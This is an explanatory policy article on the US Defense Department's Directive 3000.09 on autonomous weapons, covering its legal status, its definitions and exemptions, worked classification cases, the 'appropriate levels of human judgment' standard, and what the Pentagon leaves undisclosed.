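# DoD Directive 3000.09: public rules and undisclosed decisions on autonomous weapons

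## What the directive is and what is kept from the public

DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the United States military's policy on weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War) first issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is about two dozen pages long and free for anyone to download. It defines autonomous weapons and sets out which officials have to approve one and what they have to check first. The Pentagon does not publish which weapons went through that approval process, which passed, which failed and which skipped it.

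### An order inside the Pentagon

A directive is an order from the Pentagon's leadership to the rest of the department. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), which sets the rules for the department's policy documents, says the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must sign most directives. Directives bind the department's components, which include the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. To direct the public or another part of government, the Pentagon has to put the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations. Directive 3000.09 therefore does not bind the CIA, and it binds drone manufacturers only through what the Pentagon demands as a customer.

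The directive is also not a statute passed by Congress, so the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense can rewrite it without a vote. It contains no penalty for violations and no procedure for outsiders to file complaints about them. The chain of command is responsible for enforcing it. Congress could put similar rules into law, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a Senate panel's approval of such rules in July 2026, but that approval does not bind the Pentagon.

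Under the rulebook, the responsible office should update or cancel a directive within ten years of publication, which for the 2023 text means by January 2033. An overdue directive does not lapse automatically. The rulebook also limits directives to 12 pages and bars them from containing procedures, apart from special rules for organizational charters. The 2023 text is about twice that length and includes a detailed review procedure with a flow chart. Unless the Pentagon makes an exception, a successor would have to move some of that material into a lower-ranking instruction or manual, and the office that owned the new document would decide whether to make it public.

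### From 2012 to 2026

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the original directive on 21 November 2012. It was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). Human Rights Watch had an interest in the subject, having released its own report on such weapons with a Harvard law clinic two days before Carter signed.

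Carter's text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), was due to expire on 21 November 2022 unless the Pentagon reissued it, cancelled it or certified it as current within five years. The amended text of May 2017, still headed Department of Defense (2012), omits this clause, although its summary describes the changes as administrative updates to titles and references. The 2012 policy therefore stayed in force past that date, until Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary, approved its replacement on 25 January 2023.

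The new version of the directive made modest changes. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, did call it the first major update since 2012 when introducing an analysis by Paul Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. But *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), published by the Pentagon's news service, quotes an unnamed official calling it "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023), which wanted much more, also found that the Pentagon had revised the policy without radically changing it. The department and one of its critics agree on this, so it is probably true of the core of the policy, though some of the smaller changes matter.

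On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense, calling the directive the Pentagon's core policy document on the safe operation of autonomous weapons and warning against a hasty rewrite. No update had been publicly reported by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains current.

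### What it is for

The directive's guidelines have a fairly narrow aim of making failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons less likely and less harmful when those failures could lead to an "unintended engagement". The 2023 glossary defines this as the use of force against people or things that the weapon's commanders or operators did not intend to attack. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the commander's intent and the rules of engagement (the military's orders on when its forces may fire) allow.

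The 2012 definition was slightly narrower. It covered only force "resulting in damage" to unintended targets, as quoted in a note on the original release by the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group. Under the 2023 wording, a missile that attacks the wrong ship and misses would seem to count as well.

Both versions use "failure" broadly. The term covers coding errors, operator mistakes, lost communications, jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals), so a weapon has failed if an enemy tricks it into attacking the wrong thing. The 2023 glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and expressly excludes minimizing risk by never firing.

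The directive is about reliability and command. Its stated purpose does little to address the objection that a machine should not choose whom to kill, however accurately it chooses. In 2023, Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes for autonomous weapons, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns the weapons raise.

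### Two common errors

DoD Directive 3000.09 sets approval rules for autonomous weapons but does not ban any class of them in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, corrects "a number of news reports" that described the directive as a ban. Weapons in certain exempt categories go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval procedures. Any other autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, which means making it available for operational use. The officials can stop a weapon by refusing approval.

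An early version of this error was the claim that the Pentagon had imposed a ten-year moratorium. *US killer robot policy*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns against such weapons, recorded that reading and rejected it. The error may have come from the expiry date in Carter's text, because a hurried reader could have mistaken the policy's ten-year limit for a ten-year wait for the weapons. ICRAC's own verdict, "full speed ahead", seems to me to overstate the opposite case, given the double approval.

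The other error is to believe that a US weapon must have a "human in the loop", a person who authorizes each attack. The phrase does not appear in the 2023 directive, and the 2012 text imposed no such requirement either. Senior officers have made this mistake too. Gregory Allen collected examples in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published in 2022 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorize the engagement. Allen replied that no such requirement existed, and that the policy expressly exempted from senior review the kind of defensive use Pelini worked on.

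Allen's other example is weaker. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said in April 2021 that he would not accept lethal force against people without a human in the decision, and that he thought this was well within current policy. A commander may be stricter than the policy, so Murray's remark may not be a misreading. The news outlet Breaking Defense, however, reported the requirement as official policy.

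The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service takes this to mean human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which does not require a person to approve each shot. Its briefing uses "human in the loop" as a nickname for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The Pentagon is also allowed to build other categories of weapon.

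### Two levels of disclosure

Readers can correct both errors by reading the published directive, but they cannot find out what the Pentagon has done under it. The table shows what is generally public and what is withheld.

| | Published | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Definitions and exclusions | Which weapons the Pentagon has exempted from senior review |
| Approval | The approval steps, the responsible offices and the power to waive review | Submissions, approvals, refusals and waivers |
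| Evidence | The criteria that reviewers apply | Test results and target-selection logic |
| Use | The duty to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement | Tactics and the rules of engagement themselves |

Some of the information in the right-hand column does reach the public. For instance, Allen wrote in 2022 that no Pentagon organization had tried to take a weapon through senior review. He may well have been right, but he cited no official record, and there is no public one that would show whether his claim was true then or is still true now.

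The published directive is the main statement of the rules, but it may not include all of them. The Secretary and Deputy Secretary can also set policy by memorandum, outside the system of directives. Under Pentagon rules, those memorandums stay off the public side of the department's website unless an office obtains special clearance. Trump's June 2026 memorandum called for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, and whether the annex deals with autonomous weapons is not public.

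By publishing the rule, a state can reassure allies, legislators and its own public with little military disadvantage. Hicks presented the directive this way, as a sign of the Pentagon's commitment to responsible and lawful use. The state can also benefit from keeping secret how it applies the rule, because details of how a weapon picks its targets or where it failed in tests would help an enemy jam or deceive the weapon, and because officials then do not have to defend individual decisions in public.

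### Classified, restricted or simply not released

The enemy-jamming argument is a good reason for some of this secrecy and a poor one for the rest, so it helps to know why the Pentagon is withholding a given fact. Its rules divide policy documents not cleared for public release into classified documents, controlled unclassified documents, and documents whose release the responsible office has decided to control itself. Weapon reviews are not policy documents, but information about weapons can be divided in much the same way.

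Officials classify information when they judge that its release would damage national security. Only people with the right clearance and a need for the information may see it, and the congressional committees that oversee the military can receive it in classified reports. The existence of a classified document can still be public. The Pentagon's public website lists classified policy documents by number and date, and includes the title if it is unclassified. The Pentagon offers no comparable public index of weapon approvals.

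Controlled unclassified information is not classified, but the government still restricts who may have it. A person needs a valid department certificate and a hardware token to open a policy document of this kind on the Pentagon's website. Technical and test data can be restricted in a similar way, in which case a journalist cannot get data that a contractor's engineer may use every day.

The Pentagon also simply declines to give some information. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing, or has developed, lethal autonomous weapons. The reason may be classification, or officials may just prefer not to answer. The 2023 directive makes the Pentagon's head of public affairs responsible for approving the release of public affairs guidance on these weapons, so what officials say about them is partly a communications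 decision. A refusal that doesn't rest on classification is the easiest kind to reverse, since nobody has to declassify anything first, but it is also the hardest to assess because nobody has had to state what harm an answer would do.

The 2023 directive does not automatically classify approvals or waivers, but it does not require anyone to publish them either. An outsider who asks for the list of approved weapons and gets no answer cannot tell from the directive whether the list is classified, restricted or just unreleased.

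## Which weapons count as autonomous

The Pentagon requires senior review, which means two rounds of approval by three senior officials, only for some weapons. Whether a weapon needs it depends first on the glossary of the 2023 directive, which sorts weapons by what the operator decides and what the operator leaves to the machine.

### The definitions

Under DoD Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator, who is always a person. An autonomous weapon is classed as operator-supervised if its design lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable, even during a malfunction. It still counts as autonomous because it will keep attacking if the operator does nothing.

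A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Under the glossary's definition, software may find, track and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, rank those the operator has selected, choose when to fire and guide the weapon to its target, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

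Target selection means "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". A specific target group is "a discrete group of potential targets", and the glossary's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. A general class of targets does not qualify, and neither does a type, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft". An operator who sees eight tanks on a road and orders an attack on them has selected a specific target group, but one who orders an attack on any T-72, a Soviet-designed tank, has not, because the weapon still has to select which tanks to hit. Scharre (2023), in his clause-by-clause commentary *NOTEWORTHY*, calls this definition the most significant clarification in the new text, because the term had caused considerable confusion and determines how much a weapon can do alone before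 it counts as autonomous.

A weapon does not have to be lethal to count as autonomous under the directive. The directive's own term lacks the word "lethal", and its rules also cover non-lethal and non-kinetic force (force that does not work by physical impact, such as jamming). The Congressional Research Service, however, presents the directive's wording as a definition of "lethal autonomous weapon systems", the phrase diplomats use at the United Nations.

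### Exclusions and exemptions

The directive does not apply at all to seven kinds of system:

- autonomous and semi-autonomous cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms, with or without a crew
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, for instance by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The directive's exclusion of unguided and manually guided munitions mostly removes doubt, since these do not choose targets. Its exclusions for mines and cyber capabilities are more significant because they leave out weapons that can select targets. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, point out that a mine has no human in the loop once activated, and in a crude way a mine does select its target. The directive would also not cover code that chose and attacked enemy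 networks by itself, however much damage it did.

An exempt weapon, by contrast, must still meet the directive's standards for design, testing and training. It only skips senior review, and the acquisition rules are supposed to make officials record why. Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four categories:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to work as autonomous weapons.
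2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that strike materiel to defend bases with people in them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard. The defense must be local, and against attacks that are time-critical or that try to overwhelm the defender with numbers.
3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that strike materiel to defend deployed vehicles or vessels that are remotely piloted or autonomous.
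4. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

Materiel is the military's word for equipment. Scharre gives aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles as examples. The second exemption would therefore apparently allow a ship's gun to shoot down a piloted aircraft, although the gun could not select people themselves as targets.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is broader than it looks because, as Scharre noticed, it isn't limited to local defense against urgent or massed attacks. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it makes an armed robot dog easier to develop. That is true only if an operator can stop the robot and it fires at equipment to defend itself or another uncrewed vehicle. But the exemption sets no limit on how far away the threat may be, so a program office could argue that a drone destroying missile launchers along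 another drone's route is defending that drone.

### Five hard cases

The table applies these clauses to five cases. The answers are interpretations of the published text, because the Pentagon rarely discloses how it classifies a weapon.

| Case | Classification | Senior review? | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in defense gun on automatic | Operator-supervised autonomous | No | 1.2.d(2)(b), defense of crewed platforms |
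| Homing missile that locks on after launch | Semi-autonomous, if an operator selected the target | No | Glossary clause on "fire and forget" munitions; 1.2.d(1) |
| Drone that searches 10 km by 10 km for 40 minutes and strikes any vehicle of one type | Autonomous | Yes | Glossary, "specific target group"; 1.2.c |
| The same drone with a switch between autonomous and operator-approved modes | Autonomous in one mode, semi-autonomous in the other | Yes | 1.2.c and 1.2.d(1), weapons with both modes |
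| Software that recommends targets to a person | Not a weapon system if it stands alone; part of a semi-autonomous weapon if built into one | No | 1.1.b(7); glossary, "semi-autonomous weapon system" |

The US Navy has used the Phalanx, a Gatling gun that shoots down missiles and aircraft close to a ship, since 1980. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz's article about misreadings of the directive, explains that a person normally controls the gun. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode and the gun engages them itself. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, says the Phalanx needs no senior review because it is purely defensive. That reason is incomplete, because the exemption for defensive weapons covers only those that target materiel. A gun that fired automatically on people approaching a base would need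 review.

A weapon with an autonomous mode cannot use the semi-autonomous exemption from review, but it can still qualify for a defensive exemption, as the Phalanx does. Scharre's commentary could give the impression that all such weapons need review. He writes that a weapon with an autonomous mode "must be reviewed", and mentions the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air defense system as weapons with several modes.

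A missile that locks on after launch leaves the aircraft before its seeker, the sensor that guides it in, has found the target. Interviewed by Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz describes an anti-radar missile of this kind. The pilot believes there is an enemy radar ahead and fires. After flying some distance, the missile turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody can intervene after launch, even if the radar turns out to be on top of a school.

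The glossary classes such missiles as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker, when it switches on, will have in view only targets that an operator selected. It sets no minimum probability. Without that human choice, a homing weapon counts as autonomous. Israel's Harpy drone also homes in on radars, but nobody has to pick out a radar beforehand. As Allen explained in his CSIS paper, it can loiter over a region for up to nine hours, waiting for a signal that matches its library of enemy radars. The manufacturer openly calls the Harpy autonomous.

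The search drone is closer to the Harpy. Its operator has chosen an area, a period and a type of vehicle, but no particular vehicle or discrete group of vehicles, and a type expressly does not count as a specific target group. The drone therefore selects the target, which makes it an autonomous weapon. None of the four exemptions applies to a weapon that searches for vehicles to destroy, so the drone needs senior review unless an earlier approval covers it or the Deputy Secretary of Defense grants a waiver. The same reasoning applies to one of Horowitz's own examples, a future uncrewed fighter with authority to attack enemy bombers in a war zone, because "enemy bombers" is a class.

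The limits of 40 minutes and 100 square kilometers affect whether the drone should pass review, not how it is classified. Reviewers must check that it will finish its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal study of the duty to verify targets, finds that most definitions of autonomous weapons are ambiguous about what counts as selecting a target. "Selection" can mean the human's choice of a category together with the machine's search for a member of it, or the search alone. Under the broader meaning, an operator who chooses an area on the map and a type of vehicle is already helping to select targets, and no weapon's target selection is fully automated. The directive avoids most of this ambiguity by requiring the operator to choose particular objects, not just a type or class.

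The drone's classification can still depend on what the operator knows. Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft has found six vehicles parked in a wood, and the operator sends the drone after those six. The drone and its software are the same as before, but now a person has selected a specific target group. If the Pentagon intended the drone only for missions like this, with tactics that kept other vehicles out of its view, it would be semi-autonomous. The directive does not specify how large the search area or how long the search must be for such a weapon to count as autonomous.

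The drone is still subject to review if it has a switch between autonomous operation and operator approval. Paragraph 1.2.c expressly includes weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and it applies even if crews always leave the switch on operator approval. The directive's flow chart is looser. One question in it is whether the weapon is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system", and a program office whose doctrine forbade the autonomous setting might answer yes. The paragraph ought to prevail, since the directive offers the chart only as an aid, but an office that wants to avoid review could cite the chart.

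The directive applies to software that recommends targets only when the software is part of a weapon system. Horowitz describes the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon already uses, as a dashboard that gathers intelligence for commanders and may recommend courses of action. Sari likewise distinguishes decision-support software, which informs a decision to use force, from autonomous weapons, which apply the force. Even when the software is built into a weapon, the glossary allows a semi-autonomous weapon to show possible targets to an operator. The weapon therefore keeps its semi-autonomous exemption until the software can send a target to the launcher without a person selecting it.

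The boundary of a weapon system is unclear because the glossary leaves that term to the Pentagon's general dictionary of military terms. Scharre and Horowitz use a broad meaning that includes the launcher, sensors, communications links and targeting process, possibly spread over several platforms. Under that meaning, a recommendation program with a direct link to missile launchers would be part of the weapon. Horowitz told Schneider that he worries less about rogue drones than about senior decision-makers who trust such tools too much. If he is right, the directive's extra scrutiny does not cover the more dangerous software.

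### Why "intended" matters

The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what the Pentagon intends them to do, so one drone can meet both definitions. Suppose two military services buy the same model, with the same sensors and vehicle-recognition software. One service's procedures require an operator to confirm every target, and it approves no other way of using the drone. The other service plans to let the drone search an area and attack on its own. Only the second service needs senior review.

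Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, reports that some weapons capable of full autonomy are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Its main example is the Altius, a drone made by the American weapons company Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. However, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator has to decide whether to attack each target the drone finds. Under the directive, a US version would need senior review if it had a mode intended for attacks without that decision, and sales material can't show whether it has one.

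Mark Gubrud (2015), a critic of autonomous weapons, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that intention was the wrong test. A weapon that operates alone is not semi-autonomous just because it hits what its users wanted, he wrote: "It just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)." His main example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. The manufacturer's video showed the missile searching for an enemy fleet and picking one ship out of several, with no person in contact. The Pentagon confirmed to a *New York Times* reporter that it classed the missile as semi-autonomous. Gubrud could not tell what more the missile would have to do to count as autonomous.

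The 2023 text resolves part of that complaint. Gubrud asked whether an operator could select a target by type, and the text now rules that out. A missile sent against a flotilla that an officer has picked out is semi-autonomous, while a missile sent to find any enemy cruiser is autonomous. Another of his objections still applies. He wrote that if a human only has to nominate the target, even the robot assassin of the film *The Terminator* might qualify as semi-autonomous. A drone that searched a city for one named person would still seem to qualify, because an operator would have selected an individual target and the glossary allows the weapon to find and identify it. Paragraph 1.2.d limits the defensive exemptions to materiel but puts no such limit on semi-autonomous weapons. A drone that looks for a particular man may therefore avoid the senior review required for one that looks for any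 tank of a given model. One could argue that recognizing the man's face is itself "identification", and hence target selection by the machine, but that reading would also make most homing missiles autonomous, which the glossary is plainly written to avoid.

Some rules limit the use of intention as a loophole. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. Kahn (2023) points out in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that an older weapon that gains autonomous functions through an update has to go through review, even if it has been in service for years. A modified weapon can still qualify for an exemption, however. These rules make the stated intention binding inside the Pentagon but don't make it visible to outsiders.

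An outsider who took apart a captured drone and read its code could learn what it can do, but not whether it needed senior review. That depends on its approved modes, tactics and stated purpose, which are in documents that the Pentagon generally does not publish. Film of an attack would not show whether someone had picked out the target before launch. The same problem arose in the dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that a 2021 United Nations report said had been used in Libya. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that it had attacked autonomously, but the manufacturer, which says a human operator carries out its strikes, disputed this.

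### Operator's role or technology

There is a strong case against classifying weapons by their technology, even though doing so would let a policy avoid relying on intentions. Scharre and Horowitz separate three things that people mean by autonomy: the relationship between the person and the machine, the complexity of the machine, and the kind of task it performs. These vary independently. According to Allen, the Harpy chooses its own targets using traditional software and no machine learning. A missile with excellent image recognition may hit only the ship that an officer chose. A rule based on sophistication would require review of the missile but not the Harpy.

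Technical labels also go out of date. Allen notes that people used to call chess computers such as Deep Blue artificial intelligence and now call their stronger successors software or apps. Scharre and Horowitz found that published scales of "levels of autonomy" rarely match one another, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, abandoned levels in 2012. A technical rule can also cover the wrong function. Allen gives the example of a Pentagon official who wanted AI to optimize the flight of hypersonic weapons, which is irrelevant to the directive's threshold because it doesn't involve selecting targets.

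Classifying weapons by the operator's role leaves out their complexity, which affects risk. A program that matches radar signals and a neural network that recognizes tanks are likely to fail in different ways, yet the definitions do not distinguish between them. The directive addresses the difference elsewhere, by requiring extra testing for any covered weapon that uses AI. That division seems sensible, but a semi-autonomous weapon with unreliable AI can still be dangerous, and it will not go to the three senior officials for review.

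Gubrud's alternative, "autonomy without mystery", also looks at the operator's role but drops the question of intention. It counts a weapon as autonomous if it completes an attack without further human intervention, whatever anyone selected beforehand. This is easier to check from outside, but it would cover many homing missiles already in service. Gubrud accepted that because he had in mind an arms control treaty that could list permitted classes of weapon. If the directive used his definition to trigger senior review, three very senior officials would have to review many ordinary missiles, or the directive would need a much longer list of exemptions. Scharre and Horowitz objected that a definition which captures "wide swathes of existing weapons" is almost certainly wrong, because the worry is about future weapons. Their objection is less persuasive than the practical one, since it assumes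 that nobody has good reason to worry about existing weapons.

Sari would base a definition mainly on how the operator and the machine divide the work. For the search drone, this would mean recording that a person chose the vehicle type, the area and the time, and that the machine chose the particular vehicle. This description is more informative than a label, but the Pentagon would still need a cut-off to decide which weapons to review.

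### The case for tighter definitions

The Just Security article, published while the Pentagon was under orders to update the directive, recommended clarifying two parts of it, including what counts as a specific target group. The article takes the glossary's examples to suggest that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, but the glossary explicitly rules out general classes. The article's harder example reveals a real gap. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

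The directive supports two answers. The operator selected these tanks, so a swarm that attacked only them would remain semi-autonomous. But unless the drones can tell these tanks from others of the same model, they are in practice searching for a type. The clause on homing munitions suggests asking whether the tactics still make it likely that the drones will meet only the selected tanks. After 20 minutes in an area with other armor, the tactics probably do not. The directive also requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the commander's limits to break off or ask an operator for more input, but this helps only if someone set limits that the scattering would breach. A revised glossary could settle the question by stating when a selection expires.

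The Just Security article also raises concerns about software that works before anyone fires a weapon. The company Scale AI has promoted "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out tasks in several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. Just Security finds it unclear where this falls under the directive. Under the existing text, an agent that only makes proposals is fairly clearly decision support and outside the rules. A harder case is what the article calls a mesh of connected platforms, where one machine finds the target, another assigns it and a third fires. Together they select and engage targets without an operator, even though each might look semi-autonomous or unarmed by itself. The present definitions can cover that arrangement only if the Pentagon treats the whole network as one weapon system, which the directive does not require.

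## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

A weapon that is exempt from senior review must still be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the general standard in paragraph 1.2.a of the Department of Defense's 2023 directive.

A weapon complies if it allows people to exercise judgment, whether or not they do. A separate paragraph requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive comes closest to requiring people to exercise judgment in the first of the Pentagon's AI principles, which calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". That principle covers only AI, so it arguably would not apply to a drone like the Harpy, which finds radars with traditional software.

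The military services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies must build weapons that meet the standard and write the tactics and training for them. Combatant commanders, who run operations in the field, must then use each weapon consistently with its design, testing, training and approval. In senior review, officials check first that the design allows enough judgment, and later that the finished weapon, its tactics and its training have been shown to allow it in practice. For an exempt weapon, the organization that builds it largely decides how much judgment is enough, subject to ordinary testing and procurement oversight.

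Human Rights Watch objected in 2023 that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" is or who will determine it. For weapons that go to senior review, it is reasonably clear who decides, because the directive names the officials. But Human Rights Watch is right that the directive doesn't make clear what an appropriate level is. The glossary defines "operator" and "operating state", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment".

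### The 2018 white paper

The fullest official explanation of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a white paper the United States wrote for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Government experts held the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The paper interprets the 2012 directive, but the 2023 version kept the phrase.

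The US government wrote that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can vary with the weapon, the domain (such as air, sea or land), the type of warfare and the circumstances of the operation. It can even differ between functions of the same weapon. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the UN had already described the wording as deliberately vague for this reason.

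The appropriate level of human judgment is sometimes low. The white paper's examples are the Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot air defense systems, which can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a gunner aiming by hand. The US government expected more such cases as engineers improved autonomous functions.

It also distinguished judgment from control. An operator might control every part of a weapon but exercise little judgment if he reflexively presses a button whenever the machine recommends a strike. Conversely, automation can take control away from a person and still do what that person wants. The paper's example is an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. What the system should do is easier to settle in advance than whom a weapon should attack, because practically every pilot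 wants to avoid hitting the ground.

On this reading, people can exercise judgment before launch by setting "when, where, and how" a weapon will use force. The Congressional Research Service adds "why" in its 2026 briefing. The addition is significant because a reason, unlike a time or place, cannot be a setting on a machine. The summary is still fair, because the white paper elsewhere makes commanders responsible for the legal judgments behind an attack. The US government described the directive as a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions".

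In June 2026 a Pentagon official appeared to repeat the "human in the loop" error. The official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The official may have meant that someone always decides to launch, a much weaker assurance than most readers would take from the phrase.

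### The more concrete duties

Several specific duties come with the standard, and they are easier to break.

A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. The 2012 version mentioned only time, and Human Rights Watch counted the added geographic limit as an improvement. The directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander could set loose limits, such as a day for a drone to hunt across a whole province.

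A weapon that cannot stay within the limits has to end the engagement or get more input from an operator. Time matters even when the target is a proper one. The 2018 white paper gives the example of a ceasefire agreed after a commander authorizes an attack, when the attack may no longer be intended. A drone without a radio link cannot receive operator input or news of the ceasefire, so a short time limit set before launch is the only protection against an unintended attack.

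The controls and displays must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions the operator will perform and which the machine will. They must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules don't clearly require a way to call off an attack after launch. The Pentagon's AI principles go further by calling for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways, but they apply only to AI.

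The services must also certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. The white paper supports this requirement with studies of Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft. The US government concluded from such accidents that operator error is often the cause, and that better training and closer adherence to procedure could prevent those errors.

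The table sorts these duties by the evidence that could prove a breach. "Internal records" include classified files and files that are merely unpublished.

| Duty | Provable from public facts? | Provable from internal records? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the intended time and area | Rarely, because the orders are not public | Yes, by comparing the orders with the weapon's logs |
| Stop or ask when it cannot | Rarely; a strike long after a public ceasefire would be a strong hint | Yes, from the logs |
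| Procedures to activate and deactivate | Possibly, if a leaked or published manual had none | Yes |
| Understandable interface | Hardly, without trained operators to test it | Partly, from trials and accident inquiries |
| Certified operator training | Only if the Pentagon published an inquiry | Yes, the certification exists or it does not |
| Use consistent with testing and approval | Rarely | Yes, if the mission clearly differs from what officials tested and approved |
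| "Sufficient confidence" from testing | No | Only if the tests were missing or plainly inadequate |
| Unintended attacks at "acceptable levels" | No | Only if the Pentagon has set a threshold |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Only in an extreme case | Only in an extreme case |

So an outsider can prove very little without a leak, an admission or a published inquiry. An investigator with full access could prove a good deal, mostly about limits, logs and training, but access alone would not settle the bottom three rows.

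Even a clearly mistaken strike would not establish a breach of the directive. The directive requires measures that give "sufficient confidence" in a weapon, and a launch can go wrong even when there was sufficient confidence beforehand. A mistake would not necessarily break the law of war either. The United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), another submission to the UN talks, maintains that unintended harm to civilians from accidents or malfunctions is not in itself a violation, and that a decision must be judged on the information available at the time.

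Human Rights Watch noticed that "sufficient confidence" appears six times in the 2023 directive and never in the 2012 one, which sought to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimize failures. The new phrase is weaker, as the group says, but also more realistic, since no test program can guarantee how a weapon will behave in combat. After a failure, however, critics can no longer point to the word "ensure" and would have to show what officials knew beforehand.

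"Acceptable levels" could become a firmer test. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work that includes "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous functions. It gives no figures, but if the Pentagon has set numerical thresholds, someone with access could compare them with test results.

### "Meaningful human control"

Many states and campaign groups prefer to ask whether a person has "meaningful human control" over a weapon. *Statement on Box V* (2026), from the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, makes such control a condition of accountability and treats the user's working understanding of the system as a key part of that control. The International Committee of the Red Cross also argued in *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018) that humans must keep control over weapons and the use of force.

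For the campaign group Article 36, the problem is what the user does not know. Its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) describes weapons whose user neither chooses nor knows the specific target, or exactly when and where the force will fall. The group also supported treating a weapon as autonomous if it needs only "nominal human input" after activation. The button-presser in the American white paper is the same case, so the two sides agree at least that approving strikes by reflex is not enough.

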